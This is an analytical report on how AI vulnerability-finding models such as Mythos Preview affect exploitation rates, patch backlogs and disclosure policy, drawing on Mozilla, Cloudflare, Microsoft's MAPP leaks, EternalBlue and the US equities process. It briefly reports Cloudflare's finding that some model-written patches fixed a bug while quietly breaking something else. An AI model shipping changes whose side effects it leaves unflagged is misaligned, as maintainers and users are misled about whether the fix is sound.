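The more serious difficulty is that the share of published flaws that attackers use can fall simply because firms publish more flaws. Before the launch, about 6.5 of the flaws that the Glasswing firms published each month came under attack within three months. That number was the same afterwards, while total disclosures grew by at least two thirds. If disclosures rise from 344 to 574 a month and attackers still use 6.5 of them, the share drops from 1.9 to 1.1 percent, a 40 percent fall. The estimated fall is steeper, but its margin of error includes 40 percent.

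Zero-days are especially prone to this effect, because most enter the records only after somebody catches an attacker using them. The flaws that Mythos finds in old code usually have no known attacker, so adding thousands of them to the records almost automatically lowers the zero-day share.

Mosk found no significant change in the number of zero-days in these firms' products, which should have fallen if Glasswing had left attackers with fewer exploits. This is weak evidence against the program, because the 13 firms together have only about four zero-days a month, and the estimate is compatible with anything from a 73 percent drop to an 84 percent rise. Before the program began, attackers had also already prepared most of the zero-days they used between April and September, so any benefit would take longer to appear.

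The results are more reassuring about whether disclosure would cause a wave of attacks. For flaws exploited within three months, the estimate is consistent with a rise of up to 38 percent, but not with a doubling. Attackers had enough material to work with, since public exploit code for Glasswing firms' flaws grew by about two thirds, in line with disclosures, and a standard scoring system rated the new flaws as likely to be attacked as the old ones. One possible explanation is that attackers can work on only a limited number of flaws at a time and already had enough good ones.

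The pattern is similar across the whole software industry. *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (VulnCheck, 2026) recorded 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026. That was 1.4 percent of the CVEs published in the period, down from 1.9 percent a year earlier. Combined with Epoch AI's totals, these rates imply that newly exploited flaws rose by about a tenth while published CVEs rose by almost half. Most of the half-year had passed before Glasswing could have had much effect on the share.

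VulnCheck also found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws credited to AI tools, and one of the 126 it could link to Glasswing. Such small counts are weak evidence about flaws that are only a few months old. Other trackers disagree about the trend. Rapid7 (2026), a company that sells security monitoring, reported that newly exploited vulnerabilities rose by as much as 40 percent in the second quarter.

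### How large vendors kept up

Finding flaws helps users only if someone fixes them. Mosk measured repair times using records from the Zero Day Initiative, a program that passes outsiders' findings to software makers and notes the date. Relative to other vendors, Glasswing firms fixed these flaws no more slowly than before the launch, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. Linux distributions, which package open-source software for users, took a median of one day to ship a fix for a published Glasswing flaw, the same as before the launch.

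Both measures cover only flaws that someone has fixed and published. They omit reports still in a vendor's queue, which makes recent repair times look better than they are. Anthropic said in May that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mosk's estimate for the 13 firms implies only about 470 additional disclosures a month, of any severity. Some of the difference is work like Cloudflare's that never reaches the list, but much of it was probably flaws still waiting to be fixed and published.

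Mozilla has published the most detailed account of a vendor that did keep up. It fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. The April total included the 271 bugs that Mythos Preview found for Firefox 150, of which Mozilla rated 180 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

Before Mozilla's engineers got Mythos, they had built a system around the public model Opus 4.6. The system used many copies of the model to search particular files. To report a bug, a copy had to write a test that triggered it. The system then removed duplicates and passed the remaining reports into Mozilla's normal repair process. When Mythos arrived, the engineers only had to swap the model. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and others sorted reports, tested fixes and managed releases.

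Mozilla gives a high rating to any memory error of a dangerous type without building an exploit, which leaves more time for repairs, so the rating does not mean that an attacker could have taken over the browser. Firefox also confines each website's code to a restricted process called a sandbox, so an attacker usually has to combine several flaws. In the logs, Mythos repeatedly tried one way out of the sandbox that Mozilla had already closed off with a design change, which stopped a whole family of attacks without anyone having to find each bug.

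Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defects are finite, and that once finding them is easy for everyone, attackers lose the advantage they had from spending months on a single bug. Firefox would then be in the phase of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model where more searching by both sides helps the defender. The 271 fixes do not prove this. A series of equally thorough scans that each found fewer old bugs would be better evidence, and Mozilla said in May that it had not yet run out of old bugs to find.

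Cloudflare's engineers were more cautious about patching quickly. They had heard of security teams trying to install patches within two hours of a flaw's publication. If testing whether a patch breaks anything takes a day, a team can meet that target only by skipping the tests. Cloudflare also let the model write patches, and a few fixed the original bug while quietly breaking something else. Its engineers recommend designing systems so that attackers cannot reach a flaw, or gain much from it, before the patch arrives.

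When Cloudflare ran other leading models through the same system, those models found a fair number of the bugs that the restricted model had found. But they tended to stop before showing that an attacker could combine several small bugs into a serious attack, so people had to decide which bugs were urgent.

### The queue in open-source projects

Most open-source projects have far fewer staff than Mozilla. Anthropic has scanned more than 1,000 of them itself, mainly with Mythos Preview, and publishes what happens to the findings.

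By May 22, 2026, the scans had produced 23,019 candidate flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 as high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6 percent) as real flaws, but rated only 1,094 as high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time had not yet passed. Some had probably shipped fixes without announcing them, and many were overloaded. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier, a security expert, found something "fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic withheld the details outsiders would need to check it.

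We can use the later counts to test the first of these reasons. The table covers flaws of every severity. The May figures for reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to an open-source security mailing list, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
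| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The 90-day period for every report in the May column ended in August. Even if all 629 patches were for those first 1,596 flaws, about 60 percent of the flaws still had no known patch in November, so recent reporting alone does not explain the delay.

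Between the two dates, Anthropic sent maintainers about 149 reports a week, and maintainers patched about 23 flaws a week. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the flaws already reported, even if no new ones arrived. The true backlog is smaller if some patches went unnoticed or some reports were wrong. But most of the 37,966 candidates had not yet reached a reviewer.

Most reports reach maintainers without outside review. By November, outside firms had checked 1,862 of the 5,087 reports before they went out. Anthropic had sent the other 3,225 directly, in some cases because maintainers asked for unreviewed findings. Sending reports directly gets warnings out sooner but leaves maintainers to find out which ones are false. The firms had also confirmed about 4,100 more flaws than had gone out as reviewed reports. Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report everything reviewers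 have confirmed.

Outside checks suggest some caution about the quality of the findings. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that the model produces, so the largest number in the table is not a count of vulnerabilities. By November, reviewers had accepted 94 percent of the 6,376 candidates they examined. The accepted candidates include flaws that somebody had already reported, and real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix because they fall outside what the software is meant to protect against.

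Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. When nearly every finding is rated high or critical, the rating no longer helps maintainers choose what to fix first. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, also found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws in September, while its detailed ledger showed only 202. In 18 cases, maintainers had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Other people can evidently find flaws that Anthropic has found but not yet reported, and some of those people may be attackers.

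### Why repair became the limit

A model can search a thousand projects in parallel because its copies can work independently, but repairs go through the few people who know each project and have the authority to change it. For the caption bug, the image library's maintainer has to reproduce the crash, check whether an attacker can reach it, and write a length check that does not reject old photos with valid captions. The fix then needs testing on every system the library supports before release. A model can help at each step, but someone still has to decide whether the result is right.

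Anthropic's own figures show that how quickly flaws are patched depends heavily on who owns the code. Serious bugs that Mythos found in open-source projects took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. In the same spring, business customers of Anthropic's scanner, Claude Security, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, about 30 times the weekly rate for the flaws Anthropic reported to open-source projects. These customers were using Opus 4.7, a public model, but they had paid staff repairing their own code and did not need to persuade volunteer maintainers to make the fixes.

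Under these conditions, a better search tool mostly lengthens the queue of unrepaired flaws. If a volunteer can repair three flaws a month and six reports arrive each month, doubling the reports to twelve helps only if it lets the volunteer pick the worst flaws first. The head start can even hurt such a project, because the queue grows while attackers' tools improve, and each week a flaw waits counts against the roughly 11 weeks that a lead had to last in the game.

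Vulnerability records also don't show whether users installed a fix. Anthropic counts a patch as soon as the software's maintainers release it, and Mosk could not observe installations. One flaw on Anthropic's dashboard was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library in billions of devices, and would have let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a bank's website is genuine. The wolfSSL maintainers have fixed it, but Anthropic's count does not show how many of those devices have the fix.

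## Coordinated disclosure as a precedent

Defenders had early access to dangerous knowledge long before AI models could find flaws. Coordinated disclosure gives people who learn of a flaw before publication a head start on that flaw only, and some of them have leaked what they learned.

### From private report to publication

The finder of the caption bug writes to the image library's maintainers and names a date, often 90 days away, on which she will publish the details whether or not a fix exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches other companies' software for flaws, did much to make 90 days the norm. It allows 14 extra days if a patch is nearly ready. When a vendor patches in time, the team waits 30 days after the patch before it publishes technical details, so that users can install it. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets seven days to patch it.

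The maintainers may also have to tell others that have built the library into their own software, such as the printer's maker and the companies that package Linux. If the library's patch came out first, attackers could learn about the bug from the patch and exploit it in the printers. The maintainers can avoid this by sending the patch ahead under an embargo, an agreement to keep the flaw secret until a set date, when everyone publishes together. Each extra recipient protects more users on that date but also adds a place where the secret can leak, and companies that aren't told in advance learn of the flaw when attackers do.

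### Why the finder sets a deadline

A vendor that believes a flaw is secret has little reason to hurry. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a body acting for the public that sets a protected period, the time before it publishes the flaw, and a vendor that then decides when to release a patch. In the model, working faster costs the vendor more, while its users bear most of the losses from delay.

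Suppose a patch finished in t weeks costs the vendor $320,000 divided by t. While the flaw is secret, the few attackers who know it cost users $5,000 a week, and a quarter of that comes back to the vendor through lost customers. In thousands of dollars:

total cost to vendor and users = 320/t + 5t

cost the vendor considers = 320/t + 1.25t

The total cost is lowest when the vendor takes 8 weeks to patch the flaw, but the vendor's own cost is lowest at 16 weeks, so without a deadline the vendor takes twice as long as it should. Now suppose that publishing the flaw before a patch exists raises users' losses to $80,000 a week and the vendor's share to $20,000.

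| Deadline | Patch ships | Cost of the patch | Users' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Week 16 | $20,000 | $80,000 | $100,000 |
| 8 weeks | Week 8 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| 2 weeks | Week 4 | $80,000 | $170,000 | $250,000 |

With an 8-week deadline, the vendor releases the patch on the last day, and nobody has to carry out the threat to publish the flaw. A 2-week deadline gets the patch out even sooner, but for two weeks before it arrives, users are exposed to every attacker who reads the announcement. The dollar figures are invented for illustration, but the general result is from Arora and colleagues, who found that vendors usually patch later than is best for society and that a shorter protected period can correct this. They also found that giving a vendor more time does not always produce a better patch.

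The deadline speeds up a fix only if the vendor can work faster. If the image library has one volunteer who needs 20 weeks regardless, an 8-week deadline leaves the flaw public and unpatched for 12 weeks. Many of the maintainers who receive Anthropic's reports are more like this volunteer than like a company that can reassign programmers.

*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* uses a different model to examine whether vendors should reveal flaws at all, since every update does so to some extent. The model is a game between software vendors, users who decide whether an update is worth the effort of installing, and a hacker. Disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker can search for zero-days with little effort. If searching is hard, the update reveals a flaw that would otherwise have stayed hidden, and users who skip the update are left exposed. AI models make searching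 easier, which on this reasoning strengthens the case for fixing flaws openly rather than leaving them unfixed and hoping nobody finds them.

Evidence from real vendors supports the idea that pressure speeds repair. In a study published in 2010, Arora, Telang and two colleagues followed flaws recorded by CERT, a US center that coordinates disclosure, and by the security site SecurityFocus. Once a flaw was public, the vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if a vendor had a 4 percent chance of finishing a patch each week, disclosure would raise it to almost 10 percent and cut the average wait from 25 weeks to about 10. The flaws that became public early were not chosen at random, so they may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure. The study also measures the effect of actual disclosure more directly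 than the effect of the threat of it.

Project Zero's own figures come closer to testing the threat of publication, though they have no comparison group. From 2019 to 2021 the team reported 376 flaws under its 90-day deadline, and vendors fixed 93 percent of them. Most of the fixes met the deadline, and about a tenth needed the extra 14 days. The average time to fix fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021. Linux developers took 25 days on average over the three years, Apple 69 and Microsoft 83. The vendors are mostly large organizations with paid security staff, and each handled a few dozen reports a year from a team known for publishing on time.

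### Attacks before and after publication

A deadline puts users at risk, and how much risk depends on what attackers do once a flaw is public. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) studied this using the antivirus company Symantec's records of about 300 million different program files, harmless and malicious, that customers had downloaded on 11 million computers. For each known flaw in Windows software, the researchers identified malicious files that exploited it, then searched the records for the earliest download of one. If that download came before the flaw was published, they had found a zero-day attack.

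They found 18 such flaws from 2008 to 2011, including 11 not previously known as zero-days. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before the flaws were published, ranging from 19 days to 30 months. Attacks on 15 of the 18 flaws reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After publication, attacks using each flaw increased by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

If a few attackers already have the flaw, a 90-day embargo therefore leaves their targets without a warning while the vendor works on a fix. Project Zero's seven-day rule is meant to limit this risk, but it helps only when somebody has noticed the attacks. Publishing early, however, can expose millions of people who were of no interest to the first attackers.

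The huge increases need some caution because Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads before publication and antivirus detections after it, which are different measures. They also studied flaws for which attackers already had working exploits that other criminals could copy. If only an honest finder knew of a flaw, attackers would have no working exploit before publication. The records cover only Symantec customers who agreed to share data. The method also missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's analysts had listed, mostly because it could not follow attacks through websites, documents or files that change their own code.

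Of the other flaws that attackers eventually used in malicious files, 42 percent were under attack within 30 days of publication. That figure excludes published flaws that attackers never used. In Mosk's data for 2026, attackers used fewer than 2 percent of the Glasswing firms' flaws within three months.

More recent figures show that the first attacks now come sooner. Google's reported average had already dropped to five days by 2023. VulnCheck found that about 29 percent of the flaws newly exploited in 2025 were attacked on or before the day their CVE was published, up from about 24 percent in 2024. Microsoft (2026) says in its annual report on digital defense that AI has compressed the security cycle "from days to minutes", though this describes the pace of the work more than any measured time to attack. When attackers use a flaw on the first day, only defenders who heard about it earlier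 have any time to prepare.

### What a patch gives away

Comparing old code with new reveals a flaw even when both versions are compiled, as most commercial software is, and the analyst can't read the added line. The analyst runs a tool that matches each function in the old version with its counterpart in the new one and sets aside those that have not changed. In the image library, that might leave three functions out of 1,000, one of which now checks a number against 256 just before it copies some bytes. The analyst knows at once which number in the file to change to cause a crash, and then has to turn that crash into a working exploit.

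Skilled people could do this quickly long before AI models could help. Microsoft (2008) complained that exploit code followed its monthly updates "sometimes within hours of release". Xiao and colleagues' $2,000 Windows exploits matter mainly because they show how cheap this skill has become. In 2008 a company that took a month to install a patch was partly protected because few people could work backwards from the patch to an exploit, and those people had limited time.

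Installation has not sped up to match. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organizations fully fixed only about 54 percent of the flaws in firewalls and other devices at the edge of their networks during the year. The median time to a full fix was 32 days. Organizations have some reason to hesitate. Bilge and Dumitras cite one study that found bugs in more than 10 percent of security patches, and another that found a typical Windows user had to manage 14 separate update mechanisms.

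Even a fast response can be too late. In March 2021 Microsoft released patches for Exchange, its email server software, while attackers were already breaking in. Ten days later, 82,000 Exchange servers were still unpatched, according to Krebs (2021). Microsoft had counted nearly 400,000 at the start of the month, so most owners had moved quickly. But on the servers they reached, the attackers had been leaving web shells, small programs that let them return later, and installing the patch doesn't remove a web shell.

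### Microsoft's early warnings to security firms

The closest precedent for Project Glasswing is the Microsoft Active Protections Program, or MAPP, which began in 2008. Every month, Microsoft tells selected security firms about flaws that its next update will fix. The firms write rules for their own products that recognize and block attacks, but they cannot repair Windows itself. If Microsoft made the image library, a member could write a rule that stops any image with a caption longer than 256 bytes from reaching the hospital's archive. The hospital would then have some protection until it installed the patch.

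When the program started, Adegbite (2008) explained in *Security through Collaboration* that security firms had been taking apart each update to learn what it fixed, just as attackers did, and that the program would spare the firms that work. Microsoft (2009) reported that one member, Sourcefire, said the time it needed to analyze a flaw, write a proof of concept and build a detection rule fell from about eight hours to two. This is a real gain when exploits appear within hours. But the figure is one firm's estimate of its own working time, published in a Microsoft press release, and it does not measure how many attacks the rules stopped.

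The program had 47 members in 2009, and Microsoft's *How MSRC coordinates vulnerability research and disclosure while building community* (2025) reports more than 100. Members sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not sell tools for attacking networks, which excludes makers of penetration-testing software. They must also use the information they receive, and a member that does too little can lose its place. Microsoft's current rules require members to send comments on the information ten days after each update and to report after 30 days which flaws they built protections for and what those protections detected.

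#### A leak in 2012

On March 13, 2012, Microsoft patched a flaw in Remote Desktop, a feature for controlling a Windows computer from elsewhere. Two days later, code exploiting the flaw was online. Luigi Auriemma, who had found the flaw, recognized his own work in the code. According to SecurityWeek, he had given his code to the Zero Day Initiative, which denied leaking it, and parts of the public version carried markers that Microsoft's security team had added. Wee (2012) acknowledged in *Proof of concept code available for MS12-020* that the details appeared to match what Microsoft had sent to members.

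In May, Microsoft identified the source as Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese network security company. In *MAPP Update*, Wee (2012) announced that the company had breached its agreement and that Microsoft had removed it from the program. This is the only one of the three episodes in which Microsoft publicly named a member as responsible.

The damage was probably limited. The public code could crash a computer but not take it over, and it appeared after the patch, so anyone who installed the update was safe from it. Microsoft's announcement does not say whether someone at the company acted deliberately.

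#### Suspicions in 2021

The Exchange attacks were far more serious. They began in early January 2021, weeks before Microsoft told any members about the flaws. Sources quoted by TechCentral said Microsoft shared details with top-tier members around February 18. SiliconANGLE (2021) reported that the attacks spread widely around February 28, and that several security firms found the attackers' tools resembled the proof-of-concept code members had received the week before. Microsoft released its patches on March 2.

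A leak from the program cannot explain the attacks in January, but it might explain why they spread. Microsoft's inquiry focused on at least two Chinese members, according to TechCentral's unnamed sources. Gizmodo Australia reported that about 10 of the program's 80 members were Chinese at the time, and that Microsoft said it had seen "no indications" of a leak from inside the company. The similar code is better evidence than the dates alone, but the code could still have leaked another way, because the same proof of concept had passed from an outside researcher to Microsoft before any member saw it.

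The attackers may also have acted without a leak. Schneier notes in *More on the Chinese Zero-Day Microsoft Exchange Hack* that they either knew or guessed that their exploits would soon be worthless. A group that expects a patch has a strong reason to use its exploit on as many servers as possible first. Four years later, news reports still described the two companies' role as suspected.

#### SharePoint in 2025

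The next suspected leak concerned SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organization. A researcher from the Vietnamese company Viettel demonstrated the key flaw at a hacking contest in Berlin in May 2025 and won $100,000, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws*. Microsoft notified program members on June 24, July 3 and July 7. It first saw attempts to exploit the flaws on July 7, the day before it released a patch. Attackers later breached more than 400 companies and government agencies, including the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed groups linked to China for at least some of the attacks, and Beijing denied involvement.

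Satter's *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* makes clear that the case for a leak rests on the timing. The timing is suggestive, but members receive warnings every month, so an attack that began on a random day in the four weeks between the June and July updates would have had about an even chance of coming after the first notice. People at the contest also knew in May that SharePoint had a serious flaw, and another group could have found it independently. Many of the break-ins came later in July, after attackers had worked out how to get around the first patch, which they could do without inside information. Microsoft's spokesperson said there were "multiple working theories on the cause", and the company did not publish a conclusion.

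#### What Microsoft changed

In July 2025, without waiting for proof, Microsoft stopped sending proof-of-concept code to program members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025). These members would instead get a general written description at the same time as the patch. The program had at least a dozen Chinese members. A 2021 Chinese law requires any company or researcher who identifies a flaw to report it to a ministry within 48 hours, so a member there could pass on Microsoft's warnings without breaking Chinese rules.

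The program now has four tiers. An older description by Microsoft lists only three, with a single tier for beginners.

| Tier | Notice before the monthly update | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours, general information only | Firms with a legal duty to report flaws |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | New members without such a duty |
| ANS | 5 days | Experienced members that share data on attacks |
| Validate | By invitation | Highly trusted members that test Microsoft's guidance |

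Shorter notice reduces the effect of the reporting law. A firm that learned of a flaw five days before the patch would have to tell the ministry at least three days before the patch. With six hours' notice, the legal deadline falls almost two days after the patch. A firm could still report sooner, so Microsoft also withholds the code.

Vetting individual firms would have been harder. Chinese security companies differ in how willing they are to go beyond defense into offensive hacking, according to experts interviewed for The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025). Mei Danowski, who studies the industry, still thought it reasonable for Microsoft to choose established companies that were not on a sanctions list. But checking a sanctions list doesn't reveal what a government may later demand of a member that has behaved well so far. The new rule relies on the law where a member operates,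 which Microsoft can check, but it also treats honest firms in the countries it covers as risks.

### An embargo that chose the wrong people

A disclosure list can fail without a leak if it is badly chosen, though leaks get more attention. In June 2017, Project Zero told Intel and other chip makers about the flaws later named Spectre and Meltdown, which could let one program read another's private data. The flaws affected most of the world's computers, and the repairs involved processors, operating systems and cloud services. The chip makers and the largest technology companies worked on the repairs in secret for seven months.

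In January 2018 the Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told a small group of customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, about the flaws in its processors before it told the US government. An official at the Department of Homeland Security said staff there had learned of the flaws from the news. Nobody has shown that the Chinese government used the early warning. Smaller cloud providers also got no early warning, even though they rent the same processors to many customers at once, and one program spying on another does the most harm on shared processors. They had to start their repairs when the flaws became public and attackers could read about them too.

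The embargo then ended six days early. Linux developers work in public, and outsiders noticed them rushing a large change to how the system separates programs' memory. The Register, a technology news site, concluded that Intel's processors must have a serious flaw and published the story. Intel and its partners had kept the flaw out of the news for months, but they could not repair Linux without giving outsiders clues about it.

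Intel's list sensibly included the companies whose engineers had to write the fix, but it was poorly suited to protecting people on the day of publication. A developer that gives a model to the largest software makers makes a similar choice, and the small cloud providers are in much the same position as the printer's maker.

### From one flaw to a whole model

Even if members are carefully chosen, a larger program is more likely to leak. Suppose each member has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking in any month, independently of the others. Over a year, a program with 12 members would have a 13 percent chance of at least one leak, and one with 100 members would have a 70 percent chance. Microsoft's experience is consistent with this risk, though one confirmed leak and two suspected ones are too few to estimate the real rate. Anthropic and OpenAI now give access to far more people than Microsoft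 does, and for months instead of days.

The code that leaked in 2012 also differed from access to a model, because it worked against one flaw and lost value each time someone installed the update. A person who gains access to a model can look for flaws in any program and, when a vendor patches one, look for another, so no patch makes the model harmless. Microsoft could reduce the danger of a leak by giving defenders a written description of the flaw instead of code. The closest equivalent for a model is to give defenders only its findings, which leaves the same problem as coordinated disclosure, protecting a report about a single flaw.

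In other respects a developer has more control than Microsoft, which cannot take back a document it has sent or see who reads it. A developer can monitor requests and close accounts, unless someone steals the model.

A developer's logs could make a leak easier to trace by showing which account had asked for a particular exploit, just as the markers in Auriemma's code helped show where it had come from. But an attacker might use the model only to find the flaw and then write the exploit with another tool, which would make the leak harder to trace. Investigators would have to search the logs of every program with a comparable model, without knowing whether any model had been involved. In 2021 Microsoft named nobody, even though it had a known piece of code and about 80 members to consider.

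The recipients also do different work. A member of Microsoft's program can finish a blocking rule in hours and send it to customers the same day, without waiting for Microsoft or requiring the hospital to take its archive offline. The flaws that Glasswing members find usually stay dangerous until someone repairs them and users install the patch. A few days' notice is therefore enough for Microsoft's members, while a defender in *The Oracle's Gambit* needed about 11 weeks. Developers could narrow this difference by also giving early findings to security firms that can block attacks during repairs.

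Microsoft's reporting rule would be easy to copy. Some weeks after giving members a new model, a developer could ask them how many flaws they had confirmed, how many they had fixed, and how many of those fixes had been installed. It could then give the places of inactive members to others. Without such a rule, a company that hardly uses its access can keep it, which adds to the chance of a leak.

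The deadline is harder to apply to model access. If Anthropic announced that a model would reach the public without cyber safeguards in 24 weeks, software makers would have the same reason to hurry as a vendor facing Project Zero, and more reason than under an open-ended restriction. But the finder of the caption bug sets a deadline for one vendor, who knows exactly what to fix. A model's release date would apply to every vendor at once, including those that never had access and do not know which flaws the model would find in their products. For vendors without access, the date would work like the two-week deadline in the table, which is too short to meet and harms their users more than having no deadline.

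## Government decisions to disclose or keep vulnerabilities

A finder who follows coordinated disclosure wants the flaw fixed. An intelligence agency that finds the caption bug might prefer to use it, for example to read a foreign ministry's files, which works only while the bug is unpatched. During that time, the hospital's archive is open to anyone else who finds the bug. Whether to disclose a flaw and whom to give access to a model both depend on how soon someone hostile will find the same flaw or get the same capability.

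### How the US process works

The US government decides whether to disclose or keep vulnerabilities through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, or VEP. For years it said little about the process. Calls for openness grew after a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked the National Security Agency's (NSA) attack tools, according to Dark Reading's *White House releases new charter for using disclosing security vulnerabilities* (2017). The White House published the VEP's charter in November 2017.

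Ten departments and agencies sit on the review board. They include Defense, the CIA and Justice, which may want to use a flaw, and Commerce, Treasury, Energy and Homeland Security, which mostly want to protect the people exposed to it. The NSA, which also serves as the board's secretariat, has interests on both sides because it breaks into foreign systems and protects US ones.

A flaw enters the process if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. The agency that found it sends it to the secretariat with a recommendation, and the other agencies have five business days to agree or object. If they can't settle a disagreement, the board votes, and a losing agency can appeal to the White House. When the board decides to disclose, the government aims to tell the vendor within seven business days, under the charter. Once a year, the board reviews each flaw it has kept secret.

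The charter lists questions for members to consider. For the caption bug, the defensive questions would include how many systems use the image library, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the bug, and whether users would install a patch. The board weighs these against the bug's value for spying or police work and whether the agencies have another way to get the same information. It also considers how relations with companies and allies would change if they learned that the government had known about the bug.

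The charter says that in the vast majority of cases, disclosure is clearly in the national interest. It also allows steps short of disclosure, such as telling certain organizations how to protect themselves without describing the flaw, or warning allied governments in secret.

The board does not review every flaw. An agreement with a foreign government or a private company can prevent disclosure. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party to unlock an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers, then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details. An agency can therefore avoid review by buying the use of an exploit without the details of how it works.

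### What the published counts leave out

In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. The rest included flaws it kept secret and flaws that vendors had fixed before the NSA told them.

The figure leaves out flaws that never went through review. An agency that knows of 1,000 flaws, exempts 500 under agreements with sellers, and discloses 91 percent of the rest would have disclosed only 455 of the 1,000. The percentage also counts a minor bug in an obscure program the same as a flaw that gives access to every Windows computer, so an agency could disclose 91 percent of its flaws and keep nearly all the valuable ones. The NSA did not say how long it had used the flaws before disclosing them.

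A law now requires an annual report to Congress. Zetter writes in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that the classified version must include how many flaws agencies submitted, how many they excluded from review and how many they disclosed. The public gets only an appendix. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, lists 39 disclosures for fiscal 2023. The government had first considered ten of these flaws in earlier years, so about a quarter of the disclosures came after a period of secrecy.

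Outsiders can't calculate a disclosure rate from the 39 without knowing how many vulnerabilities were submitted or excluded. The appendix also lists the number of disclosed flaws known to have been patched as "unknown", so the government had notified someone about each flaw but could not tell the public whether this made any user safer.

The count does show the scale of the process. Anthropic reported 5,087 flaws to open-source maintainers by November 2026, about 130 times as many as the whole US government disclosed in fiscal 2023. Ten agencies can't debate thousands of flaws one by one. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the growing number of AI-found flaws requires the United States to change how it decides which ones to keep for its own operations.

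### EternalBlue

The best-known vulnerability that a government chose to keep secret was in the part of Windows that shares files and printers across a network. The NSA built an exploit for it called EternalBlue, which could take over a computer without its user doing anything. Former officials told the Washington Post in 2017 that the agency had used EternalBlue for more than five years, and that some staff had worried about what would happen if it leaked.

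After the NSA learned that its EternalBlue exploit had been stolen, it warned Microsoft, which released a patch on March 14, 2017. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later. On May 12, the WannaCry ransomware, which the US and British governments later attributed to North Korea, used EternalBlue to spread automatically between unpatched computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 81 of the 236 hospital and health service trusts, and the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. In June, a Russian attack called NotPetya used the same exploit along with stolen passwords, and spread from Ukraine to companies around the world.

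If the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it, hospitals would have had years to install the patch instead of 59 days. Some would still have missed it, since many of the computers WannaCry hit were behind on updates. But over five years a hospital replaces much of its equipment, and the new machines would have come with the fix.

Attackers may also have learned from the NSA without stealing its tools. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group, Buckeye, had used a variant of NSA tools in 2016, at least a year before the April 2017 leak. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed them from an attack it had observed. Frequent use therefore makes a flaw harder to keep secret. The same applies to an exploit that a penetration tester writes with a restricted model and runs on a network that someone else is watching.

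The 2017 leak included a finished, reliable exploit, which saved the attackers much more effort than a description of the bug would have. The warning to Microsoft limited the damage because there was only one flaw to fix and Microsoft could fix it alone.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Attackers don't need to steal a flaw they can find themselves. The likelihood of rediscovery matters both to an agency that keeps a flaw secret and to a defender who patches one. If no attacker has the caption bug or would ever find it, patching it causes the hospital a night of downtime without taking anything away from attackers.

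Two studies from 2017 gave very different estimates of how often someone else finds the same flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, a US research organization, obtained records of about 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. On average, the flaws remained publicly unknown for 6.9 years after the group found them. In a typical year, outsiders found and published about 5.7 percent of them. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 serious flaws in the Firefox and Chromium browsers, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. They estimated that a second person independently found 15 to 20 percent of these flaws within a year.

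| | RAND | Herr, Schneier and Morris |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Exploits that a private group kept secret | Flaws that people reported to software makers |
| What counts as rediscovery | Somebody else makes the flaw public | Somebody else reports the same flaw |
| What the count misses | Other groups that also keep the flaw secret | People who would have found the flaw after its repair |
| Yearly rate | About 5.7% | 15–20% |

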